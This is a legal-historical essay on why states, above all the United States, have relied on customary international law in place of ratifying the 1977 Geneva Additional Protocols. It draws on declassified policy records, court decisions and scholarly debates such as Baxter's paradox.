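The two sides also disagreed about whose practice matters most. The American lawyers wanted to give more weight to "specially affected" states, meaning those with a distinctive history of taking part in wars. Henckaerts answered that the idea came from the law of the sea, where only some states have a coast, whereas any state can end up at war. He accepted that states with more experience of war had contributed more practice, but doubted that each piece of it should count for more. If it did, a few non-parties with large armed forces could greatly influence which parts of the Protocol became custom.

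The dispute matters for ratification in the case of Rule 31, because a government worried about its control over aid agencies would find the treaty's wording safer than the study's. Under the Protocol, relief workers need the consent of the state where they operate and must keep within the terms of their mission. Rule 31 requires only that parties to a conflict respect and protect them. Bellinger and Haynes objected that no government would have agreed to such a broad rule, and mentioned ambulances that had carried fighters and explosives. Henckaerts replied that the editors had not meant to go beyond the Protocols. He said they had wanted one rule for both international and civil wars, and that in a civil war a reference to "consent from the parties" would have included the consent of rebel groups.

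The disagreement over Rule 45, which prohibits widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, was about substance. The study treats this prohibition as absolute. Bellinger and Haynes imagined a country about to fire chemical and biological weapons hidden in a rainforest. Under the rule, the intended victim could not destroy the weapons first if it expected its own strike to ruin the forest. Henckaerts answered that the threshold of damage was so high that the rule might have little practical meaning for conventional weapons. He added that the United States might be a persistent objector, but would have to make that case itself.

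A government that wants to hold another state to Rule 45 would first have to win this argument. If the other state were a party to Protocol I, the government could point to Article 35(3), which contains the same prohibition. Disputed custom is thus a poorer substitute for the treaty. States that want the protection have a reason to hope that others will ratify, but a state that disputes the custom has more to lose by ratifying, because it would give up the argument. The dispute does not extend to the rules that matter most to civilians, such as the ban on attacking them deliberately, which Bellinger and Haynes did not contest.

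### Why a state might avoid the binding form

The economic theory of loss avoidance, which Guzman and Meyer set out in *International Soft Law* (2010), helps explain why a state might accept a rule but not want to commit to it in a treaty. When a company breaks a contract, a court makes it pay damages, so the other side gains what the company loses. When a state breaks a treaty, other governments trust it less, but the injured state gains nothing from that loss of trust. Retaliation is worse, since it usually harms both sides. Breaking a treaty hurts the violator more than breaking a declaration does, so a treaty deters more violations, but more value is lost when a state breaks it anyway.

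Guzman and Meyer divide the future into three kinds of situation. In some, the states would comply with either a treaty or a declaration, so the choice makes no difference. In others they would comply only with a treaty, which is then worth having. In the rest they would violate either one, and a treaty only makes the violation more expensive. The argument can be put in symbols, although Guzman and Meyer do not do so here. The states do better with a treaty if

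p(g + d) > q(D − d)

where p is the probability that only a treaty would secure compliance, q is the probability of a violation in either case, g is the joint gain from compliance, and d and D are the losses that follow from breaking a declaration and a treaty.

Suppose g is 10, d is 2 and D is 8. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, the left side is 2.4 and the right side is 0.6, so the states should choose a treaty. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.3, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 1.8, so they should choose a declaration. By this reasoning, governments may avoid a treaty on an important matter because they think a violation is likely and a treaty would do little to prevent it.

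Guzman and Meyer compare treaties with non-binding agreements, but their theory can be extended to custom. For a state that custom already binds, d becomes the loss from breaking the customary rule. If everyone accepts that rule, d is already close to D, so ratifying adds little deterrence or risk. If the rule is disputed, the state can deny that it has broken any law, so d is low and ratifying would add much more of both. In that case, a government that thinks it might one day take reprisals would prefer to leave the matter to custom.

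The theory only partly fits a state deciding whether to ratify Protocol I. It assumes that governments choose the form of an agreement together and try to maximise their joint gains. But the Protocol is already a treaty, and a government considering joining will care mostly about its own share of the gains. It would bear the whole loss of reputation if it broke the treaty, while much of the gain from its compliance would go to people in other countries. It might therefore stay out even when its joining would make states as a group better off.

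### Which non-parties would want the rest

Whether the remaining provisions attract or deter a state depends largely on which side of them it expects to be on.

| Provision | Unwelcome to a state that | Attractive to a state that |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of civilian status | expects to fight in other countries' towns | expects fighting in its own towns |
| Protection of dams and nuclear plants | plans to bomb an enemy's infrastructure | has such plants within an enemy's reach |
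| Relaxed duty of distinction | may have to fight guerrillas abroad | would rely on guerrillas if invaded |
| Ban on reprisals against civilians | deters attacks by threatening to reply in kind | is too weak to make such threats |
| Wars of national liberation | faces a movement claiming self-determination | supports such a movement elsewhere |

A small state with a large dam, a stronger neighbour and no separatists has good reason to join if that neighbour is also a party. Iran has a nuclear power station at Bushehr, but ratifying would give it no treaty protection against Israel or the United States, because neither is a party. India and Pakistan, which are also not parties, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, so they already have some of the protection Article 56 would give them.

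Governments that have fought long wars against separatists, such as those of India, Turkey and Indonesia, would probably see more danger than benefit in the article on national liberation. They could deny that it applied to them, as states accused of colonial rule or occupation generally do, but ratifying would let their opponents cite the treaty and make a declaration under it. For a state with a powerful air force or nuclear weapons, the rules on dams, reprisals and the environment are mostly restrictions, because it has other ways to deter attacks on its own territory. Custom has done little to reduce these drawbacks, because they come from provisions that are not customary or whose customary status is still disputed.

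States that found the extra provisions attractive had good reason to ratify early, so those still outside in 2005 were more likely to be states that found the provisions burdensome. Some military powers limited that burden when they joined. Bellinger and Haynes noted that Britain and France joined on the understanding that the Protocol did not generally apply to nuclear weapons, and that Britain also reserved a right to take certain reprisals. A non-party could go further and try to exclude every provision that went beyond custom, if the other parties would tolerate it. It would then have few objections to joining, but its membership would give other states little beyond what custom already gave them.

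## How the United States accepted rules as custom without ratifying

Some governments joined Protocol I by attaching statements about the provisions they disliked. The United States considered doing the same, decided it would need too many, and rejected the treaty. It then tried to get the parts it liked recognised as custom. This is the clearest case of a government using custom in place of a treaty. Declassified papers show when officials made each decision and the reasons they gave one another.

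### From signature to rejection

The Carter administration signed both Additional Protocols on 12 December 1977. A Defense Department study that year had found no significant military problem in Protocol I except its ban on reprisals, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records. When West German defence officials raised difficulties at NATO in 1978, the State Department told its mission there that the relevant articles were largely existing custom and that the problems were less serious than the Germans thought. At that point, American officials were using custom as a reason not to fear the treaty, much as Henckaerts would in 2005.

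The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, had supported signature before doing a full military review, which they finished in May 1985, when Ronald Reagan was president. They concluded in their *Review of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1985) that the United States would need at least 23 reservations or understandings, covering some 27 articles. (An understanding states how a party interprets a provision.) They doubted that a state could ratify in good faith with so many, and expected other parties to accept some and reject others.

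Nuclear weapons were a particular difficulty. The Protocol does not mention them, and the United States had signed on the understanding that the new rules did not cover them. A formal reservation excluding nuclear weapons would have implied that the rules otherwise applied to them. An understanding avoided that implication, but other parties could reject it and still hold the United States to the whole treaty. The Chiefs proposed that, if the United States ratified, it should enter treaty relations only with states that accepted its understanding.

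The Chiefs also expected little benefit from joining. American negotiators had wanted better procedures for making states comply, better accounting for missing soldiers, and more protection for medical aircraft. The first aim mattered most, but it had failed because the Soviet bloc resisted outside supervision. The Chiefs thought an army that followed detailed combat rules while its enemy ignored them would fight less well.

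In July 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, recommended rejecting the Protocol. He wrote that it would be unacceptable even without its restrictions on military operations, because it favoured "national liberation movements" and fighters who did not distinguish themselves from civilians. His letter did not mention custom. The secretary of state, George Shultz, agreed that December. He wrote that his department had sympathised with the Protocol's aims, but that its support had always depended on whether the military found the treaty acceptable.

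Critics thought the objections were exaggerated. George Aldrich, who had been the chief American negotiator, argued in *Prospects for United States Ratification of Additional Protocol I* (1991) that the president had received misguided advice, which ignored the understandings that would have fixed the treaty's flaws. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2015) called the decision fundamentally political. If these critics are right, the government's reasons for refusing were weaker than it claimed, but they still concerned the treaty's contents and the politics of terrorism. Nobody in these exchanges argued that the United States could stay out because custom already gave it what it needed.

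### What the military wanted from custom

The Chiefs discussed custom at the end of their review. Their first concern was that the parts of the Protocol they disliked might one day bind the United States as custom even if it never ratified. They did not think this had happened yet. Only 46 states had joined the Protocol, compared with 161 parties to the Geneva Conventions, and they considered the text too complex for all of it ever to become custom. Still, they advised the government to object publicly to the unacceptable provisions, mainly Articles 50 to 58. Objecting might stop other states from accepting these rules as custom, and if it did not, the United States would be a persistent objector.

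They liked some of the provisions and advised the government to encourage other states to accept these as custom. They named the provisions on medical aircraft and missing personnel, the two subjects on which the negotiators had achieved something. In terms of the earlier model, the United States hoped to obtain much of B, the benefit of the treaty, without incurring C, the cost of its obligations.

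Custom probably could not have supplied those benefits soon. Under the 1949 Conventions, enemy forces had to spare a medical aircraft only if they had agreed to its flight plan. The Protocol protects such aircraft over friendly territory without agreement. Where the two armies are in contact, the crew flies at its own risk, but enemy forces must respect the aircraft once they recognise it as medical. Flights over enemy territory still need prior agreement. An American helicopter crew could rely on this scheme only if the soldiers below were following it too. The Chiefs themselves wrote that the rules would become custom only after other states, including the major military powers, had followed them in war for a sufficient period.

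### The declaration offered to the allies

In March 1986 officials sent the White House the State Department's plan, *1977 Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (1986). They proposed to reject Protocol I, persuade allies to do the same, and develop with them a "common declaration of principles" that would contain the Protocol's positive aspects and help those principles gain recognition as custom. They planned to approach all the NATO countries, Australia, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Among the allies, only Denmark and Norway had ratified the Protocol, and France had declared that it would not. Shultz (1986) put the same proposals to Reagan on the same day, in a document with the same title.

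American diplomats then privately pressed Britain, France and West Germany for a joint declaration. They had selected principles from Protocol I and redrafted them in language the administration could accept, leaving out the provisions on national liberation, reprisals, and dams and nuclear power stations. Archival records suggest that they wanted the declaration to relieve the pressure on the United States to ratify, give the main NATO armies common rules for fighting together, and influence which parts of the Protocol later became custom. According to a British telegram about a 1986 meeting at the State Department, the Americans also wanted to warn other countries against using their votes in treaty negotiations to override the major powers.

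Officials' wish to relieve pressure, which is inferred from their diplomacy, is the most direct evidence that they saw custom as an alternative to ratification. Shultz had already written that the government should carry out its decision so as to limit the international damage from repudiating the Protocol. An agreed list of principles would have helped, because American diplomats could have answered critics by pointing to the rules their government did accept.

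The declaration would have been soft law, so the four governments could not have created general custom just by signing it. They would also have been asking the rest of the world to adopt their version of rules that more than a hundred states had recently negotiated, a version that left out the provisions many African and Asian governments valued most.

The three allies did not endorse the declaration, and all later ratified Protocol I (Germany in 1991, Britain in 1998 and France in 2001). Britain dealt with its military concerns through understandings and declarations, which the American Chiefs had thought unworkable on the scale they needed. The three governments shared many of the American objections and were bound by the same customary law, yet they still joined, so custom alone was not enough to keep a Western military power out. A declaration by all four states might have had more effect,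 since none would have been alone in staying outside the treaty.

### Reagan's message and Matheson's list

The administration did not announce its decision until the following year. Douglas Feith had drafted a statement at the Defense Department in June 1986 (Feith 1986, *1977 Protocols Announcement of Decision*). He wanted to tell the Swiss government that the United States would not ratify but intended to "salvage the new-but-good provisions". He also reported that the ICRC was debating whether to support the American idea.

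In a message to the Senate on 29 January 1987, Reagan called Protocol I "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and declined to submit it in any form (Reagan Library, 1987). He said that the United States could devise an "alternative reference" for the Protocol's positive provisions by putting them into its own military rules and working with allies to incorporate them into customary law. He presented this as a way to deal with treaties that combined useful rules with unacceptable terms, a problem the country faced from time to time.

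In early 1987, at an American University workshop on custom and the Protocols, the State Department lawyer Michael Matheson gave the fullest account of which rules the government accepted as custom. His list was broader than the Chiefs had advised.

| Subject in Protocol I | The Chiefs' advice in 1985 | Matheson's position in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on civilians and excessive civilian harm | Object publicly to Articles 50 to 58 | Supported the main principles |
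| Precautions in military operations | Object publicly to Articles 50 to 58 | Supported all "practicable" precautions |
| Humane treatment of detainees (Article 75) | Militarily advantageous | Supported |
| Ban on reprisals against civilians | Reject | Rejected |
| Special protection of dams and nuclear plants | Reject | Rejected |
| Wars of national liberation | Reject | Rejected |

When other participants raised the previous year's Chernobyl disaster in discussing nuclear plants, Matheson's answer was vaguer than Article 56. He said only that the United States would consider the effects on civilians and try to achieve its objective without inflicting drastic harm on them.

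The legal force of Matheson's list is uncertain. He said that some of the Protocol's provisions reflected custom and that others were positive developments that should become custom in time. For many items he said that the government "supported the principle", which leaves it unclear whether the government thought the principle was already law. He also endorsed general principles more often than the wording of the articles. An enemy could have quoted his speech as evidence of what the United States believed the law was, but would have had more trouble using it to prove a breach.

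### Article 75

The government later went further on Article 75, which sets minimum standards for the treatment of anyone in an enemy's hands. The article forbids murder, torture and hostage-taking, and requires basic safeguards at trial. The Chiefs liked it because it expressly protects people accused of war crimes. Communist governments in Korea and Vietnam had denied captured Americans prisoner-of-war status by calling them war criminals.

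The status of Article 75 of Additional Protocol I mattered in American courts after the attacks of September 2001. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court found the military commissions at Guantánamo Bay unlawful, and four justices relied partly on Article 75 to explain what a fair trial required. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote completed the majority, did not join that part of the opinion because he saw no need to decide whether Article 75 was binding when the government had chosen not to join the Protocol. Ratification would have settled whether the article bound the United States, although American courts do not apply every treaty directly.

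During George W. Bush's second term, the State Department urged the administration to announce that it would apply Article 75 as a legal obligation. The Obama administration made the announcement in March 2011, in a fact sheet that accompanied the White House's *New Actions on Guantanamo Bay and Detainee Policy*. The government said it would "choose out of a sense of legal obligation" to apply Article 75 to anyone it detained in an international armed conflict, and that it expected all other nations to do the same. Lawfare's *Obama's Announcements on International Law* pointed out that this passage came at the very end, although it appeared to be one of the most significant changes in detention policy that day.

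The fact sheet's wording is odd, since a state does not choose whether custom binds it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted that the fact sheet did not call Article 75 customary law but thought the statement had that effect, because *opinio juris* means a "sense of legal obligation". The statement was also limited to international conflicts. Lawfare observed that it would have little practical significance if it did not cover al-Qaeda and Taliban detainees.

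The administration also described adherence to the principles as a safeguard for captured American personnel, in a passage reproduced in Duck of Minerva's *Not so much*. A state that has not joined Protocol I can demand Article 75 treatment from an enemy only if the article is custom, so the United States strengthened its own claim to that treatment by accepting the duty. In the same passage, the administration repeated its "significant concerns" about the rest of Protocol I. It did not ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty.

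### A position in pieces

At the end of 2026 the United States is still not a party to either Protocol. In *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*, Richard (2019), an air force lawyer, found that it had never presented a comprehensive official position on Protocol I. He tried to assemble one from scattered statements by officials. In the Protocol's text, he struck through the language the government had objected to and put in red the passages on which he could find no clear guidance or no public comment.

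He also found that official statements conflicted. Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, for example by pretending to surrender. The Defense Department's law of war manual stated that the department had not read custom as forbidding capture by perfidy, but earlier statements by the State Department's legal adviser and the Joint Chiefs seemed to contradict this. The manual gives only the department's views, and the department can revise them, as it did on the presumption of civilian status. When the department's general counsel joined Bellinger in criticising the ICRC study in 2006, he was partly defending the government's freedom to decide which of the Protocol's rules it accepted.

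That freedom is useful to the government, which can change its mind without asking the Senate or withdrawing from a treaty, but it is less useful to others. Sandoz, writing for the ICRC in *Commentary*, argued that some uncertainty about which rules are customary will always remain, and that custom is therefore "not a substitute" for formally adopting treaties. The American record supports him on the uncertainty. But a government that values flexibility may see that uncertainty as an advantage, and custom could then be a better substitute than Sandoz allowed.

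### Protocol II

Protocol II is a useful comparison because the government wanted it both as custom and as a treaty. Weinberger, Shultz and the Chiefs all favoured ratification. American diplomats encouraged other states to join, and officials hoped that most of the Protocol would become custom. When Reagan sent it to the Senate, he argued that combatants could avoid many of the worst tragedies of civil wars by following its rules (White House, 1987).

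American officials proposed minor conditions for Protocol II, and one of them would have widened the treaty. It would have given the protocol the same scope as the article on civil wars in the 1949 Conventions, which does not require rebels to control territory. The government evidently did not find the obligations too burdensome.

The Senate has nevertheless not approved Protocol II in almost forty years, even though Obama asked it to act in 2011. If custom had caused the delay, we would expect senators or officials to have argued that the treaty was now unnecessary, and the delay to have begun after custom covered the treaty's contents. But in 1987 the executive had examined the customary status of Protocol II less closely than that of Protocol I, and much of the custom on civil wars was recognized only over the next two decades.

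Domestic politics explains the delay better. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate often leaves treaties alone for decades. It has never held a vote on the convention on discrimination against women that Carter sent it in 1980, even though most of that treaty's detailed duties are not custom. The National Security Archive calls Protocol II a "dead letter" because of its association with Protocol I, which Reagan's officials had described as a gift to terrorists.

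Custom may have contributed slightly to the Senate's inaction, because the United States already accepts most of the rules and a senator who spent time on Protocol II would accomplish little. In the earlier model, this is the case where only K, the burden of the ratification process, remains. But the same facts count against Henckaerts's argument. By 2005 custom had removed most of whatever burden the treaty's obligations would have imposed, and the Senate still did not act, which suggests that those obligations were not the obstacle.

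### The law of the sea

The United States had already tried this approach with the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Reagan refused to sign the convention because it placed the deep seabed under an international authority and required mining companies to transfer technology. In March 1983 he announced that the United States would still follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation and overflight. It would respect other countries' rights in their coastal waters, as the convention described them, if those countries respected American rights. He also proclaimed an exclusive economic zone, in which the United States would control fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

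In 1994 governments rewrote the mining provisions to meet most of the American objections, and President Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not vote. When the debate resumed in 2012, Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, told the committee that the Navy had done well for two centuries by relying on custom and its own strength. He thought the convention would add too little to make up for its problems. By July, 34 senators had declared their opposition, enough to block ratification.

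This is much closer to Bethlehem's prediction than anything in the records on Protocol I. People deciding whether to approve a treaty gave existing custom as a reason not to. They had other reasons, including the payments the convention requires from oil and gas production beyond 200 miles and a general dislike of international authorities, so it is impossible to say how many votes depended on custom. But navigation was the supporters' best argument, because the Navy wanted the treaty. A senator who believed that custom already protected navigation had much less reason to accept the payments.

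The secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Martin Dempsey, were among those who favoured joining. Supporters replied that custom can change more easily than a treaty's text. Some coastal states, including China, claimed a right to restrict foreign military activities in their economic zones, and if enough others followed them, the customary rule might shift. Supporters also disliked relying so heavily on warships to contest other countries' claims.

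The first reply is only partly convincing. China is a party to the convention and interprets its text differently from the United States, so joining would not have ended that dispute. The convention also lets parties exclude military activities from compulsory dispute settlement, and the United States planned to do so.

Supporters of ratification had a stronger case when they pointed to benefits that only members receive. A non-party cannot nominate experts to the commission that reviews claims to continental shelf beyond 200 miles, or sit on the seabed authority's council. In December 2023 the United States still announced the outer limits of its extended shelf, treating the convention's formula as custom. Russia and China objected. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, without going through the authority.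 The United States has been able to use custom to act on its own view of its rights, but not to get other states to agree with that view.

### Cause and justification

The sequence of events suggests that custom did not cause the original decision not to ratify Protocol I. Weinberger had rejected the treaty before officials planned their declaration, and the Chiefs believed that most of the Protocol was not yet custom. The Reagan administration would almost certainly have refused to ratify even if treaty rules could never become custom, though it might have refused more quietly or suffered more diplomatic harm.

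The reasons later presidents left the decision in place are less clear. As the government accepted more of the Protocol as custom, ratification would have added less, and the remaining provisions were increasingly those that Americans had opposed from the start. Obama's officials could accept Article 75 in a paragraph of a fact sheet, whereas ratifying the Protocol would have required 67 votes if every senator took part. This looks like a substitution effect, but Reagan's attack had also made the treaty politically toxic, and there is no sign that Obama or any other president would have submitted it to the Senate if they had been unable to accept its rules as custom.

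A justification for staying out of a treaty can also reduce the incentive to ratify it. Part of the benefit of ratifying is that other governments stop criticising a state for staying out. If the state can answer them by accepting most of the rules as custom, it has less need to ratify. American officials seem to have believed this in 1986, since they worked hard on a declaration that would have given them such an answer. Their allies' refusal made the answer less persuasive, but the United States has kept using it.

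## How slow ratification led to reliance on custom

The Reagan administration turned to custom after deciding to reject Protocol I. Supporters of the Protocols also turned to it, partly because ratification was slow. By the end of 1982, five years after the Geneva conference, only 27 states had ratified Protocol I and 23 had ratified Protocol II. This complicates the argument that custom reduces the incentive to ratify. If lawyers develop custom because states are slow to join a treaty, low ratification can be a cause of parallel custom as well as a result.

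### Disappointment with the Protocols

The ICRC and the Swiss government had expected the conference to take two sessions at most. It took four, and in 1976 they worked privately to broker compromises because they dreaded a fifth. In private the ICRC called the outcome the most that was attainable at the time. It regretted that the texts were heavy and sometimes ambiguous, that relief workers needed a government's consent, and that delegates had deleted many articles from the draft of Protocol II at the last minute. It still assigned one of its officials, Hans-Peter Gasser, to promote ratification.

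Antonio Cassese and Theodor Meron, law professors who had advised their governments during the negotiations, were also dissatisfied. Cassese argued in 1979 that dwelling on the Protocols' defects would only make people more sceptical of humanitarian law. He wanted scholars to propose humanitarian readings of the ambiguous provisions, since nobody had the authority to settle what they meant. In 1984 he published a survey of rules he thought had become custom, including some from the Protocols.

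Meron first tried soft law. In 1983 he proposed a short declaration of minimum rights for internal violence too limited for Protocol II to cover. States would not have to ratify the declaration. Experts endorsed a text in Turku, Finland, in 1990, but states at the UN never formally approved it. Meron later complained that because diplomatic conferences often decide by consensus, a few governments can block rules that most would accept.

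Court judgments offered another way to develop the law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that common Article 3, the Geneva Conventions' only article on civil wars, was custom. In 1987, at the workshop where Matheson presented his list, Meron objected that the Court had given almost no evidence for this. But he predicted that attention would eventually shift from whether a provision reflected custom to the judgments holding that it did.

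### The *Tadić* decision

Meron's prediction came true within a decade. The UN Security Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the tribunal could try only crimes committed in international conflicts. In October 1995 the Appeals Chamber, with Cassese presiding, rejected this argument. It held that common Article 3 and the core of Protocol II had become custom, and that people who seriously violated these rules in a civil war could be tried for war crimes.

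The judges relied on the Nicaragua judgment for the status of common Article 3. Milanovic and Sivakumaran found that the tribunal's trial chamber then cited the Appeals Chamber, the tribunal for Rwanda cited both decisions, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone cited *Tadić* and the Rwandan case. All these citations led back to the Nicaragua judgment, which had set out no evidence. Milanovic and Sivakumaran see nothing especially objectionable in courts relying on each other, and it would be odd for each court to repeat the research. But this reliance means a customary rule can gain authority quickly without any new practice by states.

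The ICRC also helped to supply the evidence in *Tadić* that the rules it had campaigned for were law. For years it had appealed to governments and rebels in civil wars to respect at least the basic humanitarian rules. In a passage that Henckaerts quotes, the Appeals Chamber treated the results of these appeals as "an element of actual international practice". The ICRC study was more cautious, and used the organisation's own statements only to reinforce conclusions that the editors had reached from state practice.

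Yugoslavia had ratified both Protocols in 1979. The judges relied on custom because Protocol II does not make violations of its rules crimes, not because the government had refused to join. They could have avoided the question by finding that the war in Bosnia was international, but they chose to settle it for civil wars in general.

### The ICRC's choice

At the 1993 conference on war victims, Yves Sandoz, the ICRC's director for law, began by asking the 160 governments present why they had not joined all the humanitarian treaties. Participants recalled that the United States, India, China, Cuba and Nigeria opposed negotiating new treaties. The conference's declaration referred to clarifying the law and, where necessary, considering how to develop it, but did not call for a treaty. Two years later, when the Red Cross conference asked the ICRC to study custom, only one state objected on the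 record.

Sandoz, who had been a delegate at the negotiations of the 1970s, warned in 1996 that a general revision of the treaties would be "long, costly, and hazardous", and that governments might use it to weaken rules they had already accepted. A study of custom did not carry the same risk, because no government could make its agreement conditional on deleting a rule.

Slow ratification was probably only part of the reason for this choice. The number of parties to Protocol I nearly tripled between 1985 and 1995, although the ICRC could still worry that several states that were often at war had not joined. But the ICRC also wanted better rules for civil wars, which more ratifications of Protocol II would not have provided. Even if every state had joined both Protocols by 1990, the ICRC and the judges would have had a reason to look for custom that went further than the treaties.

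The order of events also limits what the ICRC study can show about incentives. The states that were still not parties when the study appeared in 2005 had stayed out for almost thirty years, and their absence was one reason for the study. So even if states were least likely to ratify treaties with well-documented customary rules, this would not show that custom had deterred them. Testing that would require comparing ratifications before and after a rule became custom, and adjusting the comparison because the most willing states tend to join first.

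### Whether custom reduces the number of new treaties

If courts and expert studies can extend the law, humanitarian organisations have less reason to press for a conference to negotiate a new treaty. Governments can also refuse one more easily by saying that the law is developing anyway. Custom might therefore reduce the number of new treaties as well as states' incentive to ratify existing ones.

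The record on the general rules for how armies fight and treat people fits this idea. Since 1977 governments have added only one protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in 2005, to create another protective emblem, the red crystal. They have not replaced Protocol II, although the study listed far more rules for civil wars than that treaty contains.

Governments continued to make treaties on narrower subjects after *Tadić*, however. Henckaerts counted six between 1996 and 2003, which dealt with mines and booby traps, the ban on anti-personnel landmines, the International Criminal Court, cultural property, child soldiers, and explosives left behind after a war. Bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons followed in 2008 and 2017. Most of these treaties did something that custom could hardly have done, such as setting up a court or giving armies a deadline for destroying their stocks of landmines.

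All six treaties that Henckaerts listed apply in civil wars as well as international ones. In 2001 governments also extended several older weapons agreements to civil wars. Custom may have helped by reducing what governments had to give up, as Henckaerts expected it to do for ratification. But the wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda had made atrocities in internal conflicts hard to ignore, and could explain both the judges' decisions and the treaties.

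Custom is also unlikely to have caused the shortage of general treaties. Governments and the ICRC had become wary of large conferences well before the *Tadić* decision. After the 1977 conference, the American delegation advised its government to enter future negotiations able to "get along without an agreement". The French delegation described the conference as four years of "dubious combat". Custom probably made it easier to do without a new treaty, but the governments that opposed one in 1993 would very likely have opposed it anyway.

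### Baxter's paradox

More ratifications can make custom harder to prove, because the clearest evidence of custom comes from states that have not joined the treaty. The American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed this out in 1970, and lawyers have called it Baxter's paradox ever since.

As more states join a treaty, there is less evidence of whether its rule also exists as custom, because fewer states remain outside the treaty. Suppose there are 190 states. If 40 have joined, a court can see whether the other 150 follow the rule without a treaty obliging them to. If 180 have joined, only ten remain, and some of those may never have faced the situation the rule covers.

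The extreme case is the ban on the use of force in the UN Charter, which nearly every state has joined. According to *Baxter's Paradox & the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force*, the main difficulty is finding enough relevant practice and *opinio juris* outside the treaty. For this reason, Judge Robert Jennings doubted in the Nicaragua case that customary law on the use of force existed alongside the Charter, but the Court's majority held that it did.

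Thirlway (2017), in *Professor Baxter's Legacy*, argued that the problem is smaller than it looks because, if the conduct of parties does not count as evidence, parties should not count in the total either. In the example, a court should ask what share of the ten non-parties follow the rule, not what share of all 190 states they make up. If nine of the ten follow it, the practice is general among the states that could contribute to it. Thirlway once put this argument to Baxter in a letter and remembered him conceding that it had some validity, though the letters are lost.

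Thirlway also thought that lawyers exclude too much conduct as evidence of custom. A state's conduct before it joined the treaty can still count, because it had no treaty obligation at the time. So can a party's conduct towards non-parties, since it normally owes them nothing under the treaty. But Thirlway raised the difficulty that if the custom covers only the few non-parties, a state that later withdraws from the treaty might be bound by neither the treaty nor custom.

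James Crawford, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, suggested changing the test so that a court could presume *opinio juris* when very many states have joined a treaty, and a state that disagrees would have to show that it is a persistent objector. A claims commission for Ethiopia and Eritrea had done something similar with the 1949 Geneva Conventions, although both governments agreed that those rules were custom. Crawford also pointed out that governments continue to express views on custom after they ratify. Thirlway accepted this, but doubted that such views are practice in the usual sense, because a party cannot easily show that it is following custom rather than the treaty.

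The International Law Commission's special rapporteur on custom agreed with Crawford that the paradox is not genuine. Thirlway knew of no dispute between states that had turned on it, and governments have probably given it little thought when deciding whether to ratify. In principle, however, when a non-party that already follows the rule ratifies the treaty, the rule's supporters gain a treaty member but lose useful evidence that custom binds the remaining non-parties.

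### The influence of states that stay out

A state that dislikes a rule may gain influence by staying out of the treaty. If courts and scholars look mainly at non-parties, its objection carries more weight each time another state ratifies. In the example, one state that openly rejects the rule is one of 150 non-parties when few states have joined, but one of ten when most have.

The ICRC's editors did look closely at non-parties. For each treaty, they drew up what Henckaerts called "negative lists" of the states that had not joined, and used them to find those states' practice. The study left the ban on reprisals and the three other provisions described earlier off its list of customary rules because of contrary practice by non-parties.

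This gives a government a reason to stay out that the earlier model does not include. A government that ratifies with a reservation or becomes a persistent objector can exempt only itself, and the rule may still become custom for other states. If it stays out and acts against the rule, it may help prevent the rule from becoming custom at all. That would be useful to a government that expects to need allies who are equally free to take reprisals, or that does not want to be the only state claiming an exception.

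This influence has limits. The editors sometimes decided that one non-party's contrary practice was not enough to prevent a rule from forming, as with the customary ban on killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. They also compared a state's record across several treaties. The United States had not joined Protocol I, but it had ratified the 1996 protocol on mines. That protocol contains the same principles of distinction and proportionality, so the United States could hardly claim that staying out of Protocol I showed that it rejected them.

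A state can also influence custom after joining a treaty. Britain and France had both joined Protocol I by the time of the study, but the editors noted that they and the United States had persistently objected to applying the rule on severe environmental damage to nuclear weapons. Henckaerts acknowledged that, as a result, the customary rule had not come into existence for the use of those weapons. This suggests that clear objections can matter as much as membership in the treaty.

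There is also little sign that governments have stayed out of treaties to keep their rules from becoming custom. The American Joint Chiefs did want to stop parts of Protocol I from becoming custom, but they had already found the treaty unacceptable. Blocking custom looks more like a possible benefit of staying out than a common reason for doing so.

### The articles on state responsibility

Governments have argued against making a treaty on the grounds that few states might ratify it. In 2001, after 32 years of work, the International Law Commission completed its articles on the responsibility of states. They set out when a state is responsible for what its officials or others do, what may excuse a breach of international law, and how other states may respond. The General Assembly took note of the articles and attached them to a resolution, but did not turn them into a treaty. The articles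 are soft law, so they bind states only to the extent that they reflect custom.

Courts nevertheless rely on the articles often. By 2007 courts, tribunals and similar bodies had referred to them about 130 times, and by 2016 the UN had collected almost 400 decisions. Milanovic and Sivakumaran treat the articles as perhaps the best current example of a text gaining authority through repetition, with courts citing them because other courts have done so. The American lawyer David Caron had predicted in 2001 that the articles would have more authority than their modest form suggested.

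The Commission had suggested that the General Assembly might later call a conference to negotiate a convention. Governments have discussed this every few years since, in the Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee. Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, gave perhaps the clearest warning in 2007. According to the United Nations record, it said that a convention without wide adherence could weaken the articles' "current force and practical authority". Austria had a similar concern but drew a different conclusion, saying it would support a treaty only if states were likely to ratify and accept it.

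Opponents of a convention have repeated these points for almost two decades. The United States Mission to the United Nations doubted in its *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (October 2025) that a convention would win widespread acceptance. It said that states were much more likely to accept rules that develop through practice, and feared that negotiators would reopen rules that were already well accepted. The United Kingdom asked in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) whether the risk was worth taking when courts and governments already used the articles widely.

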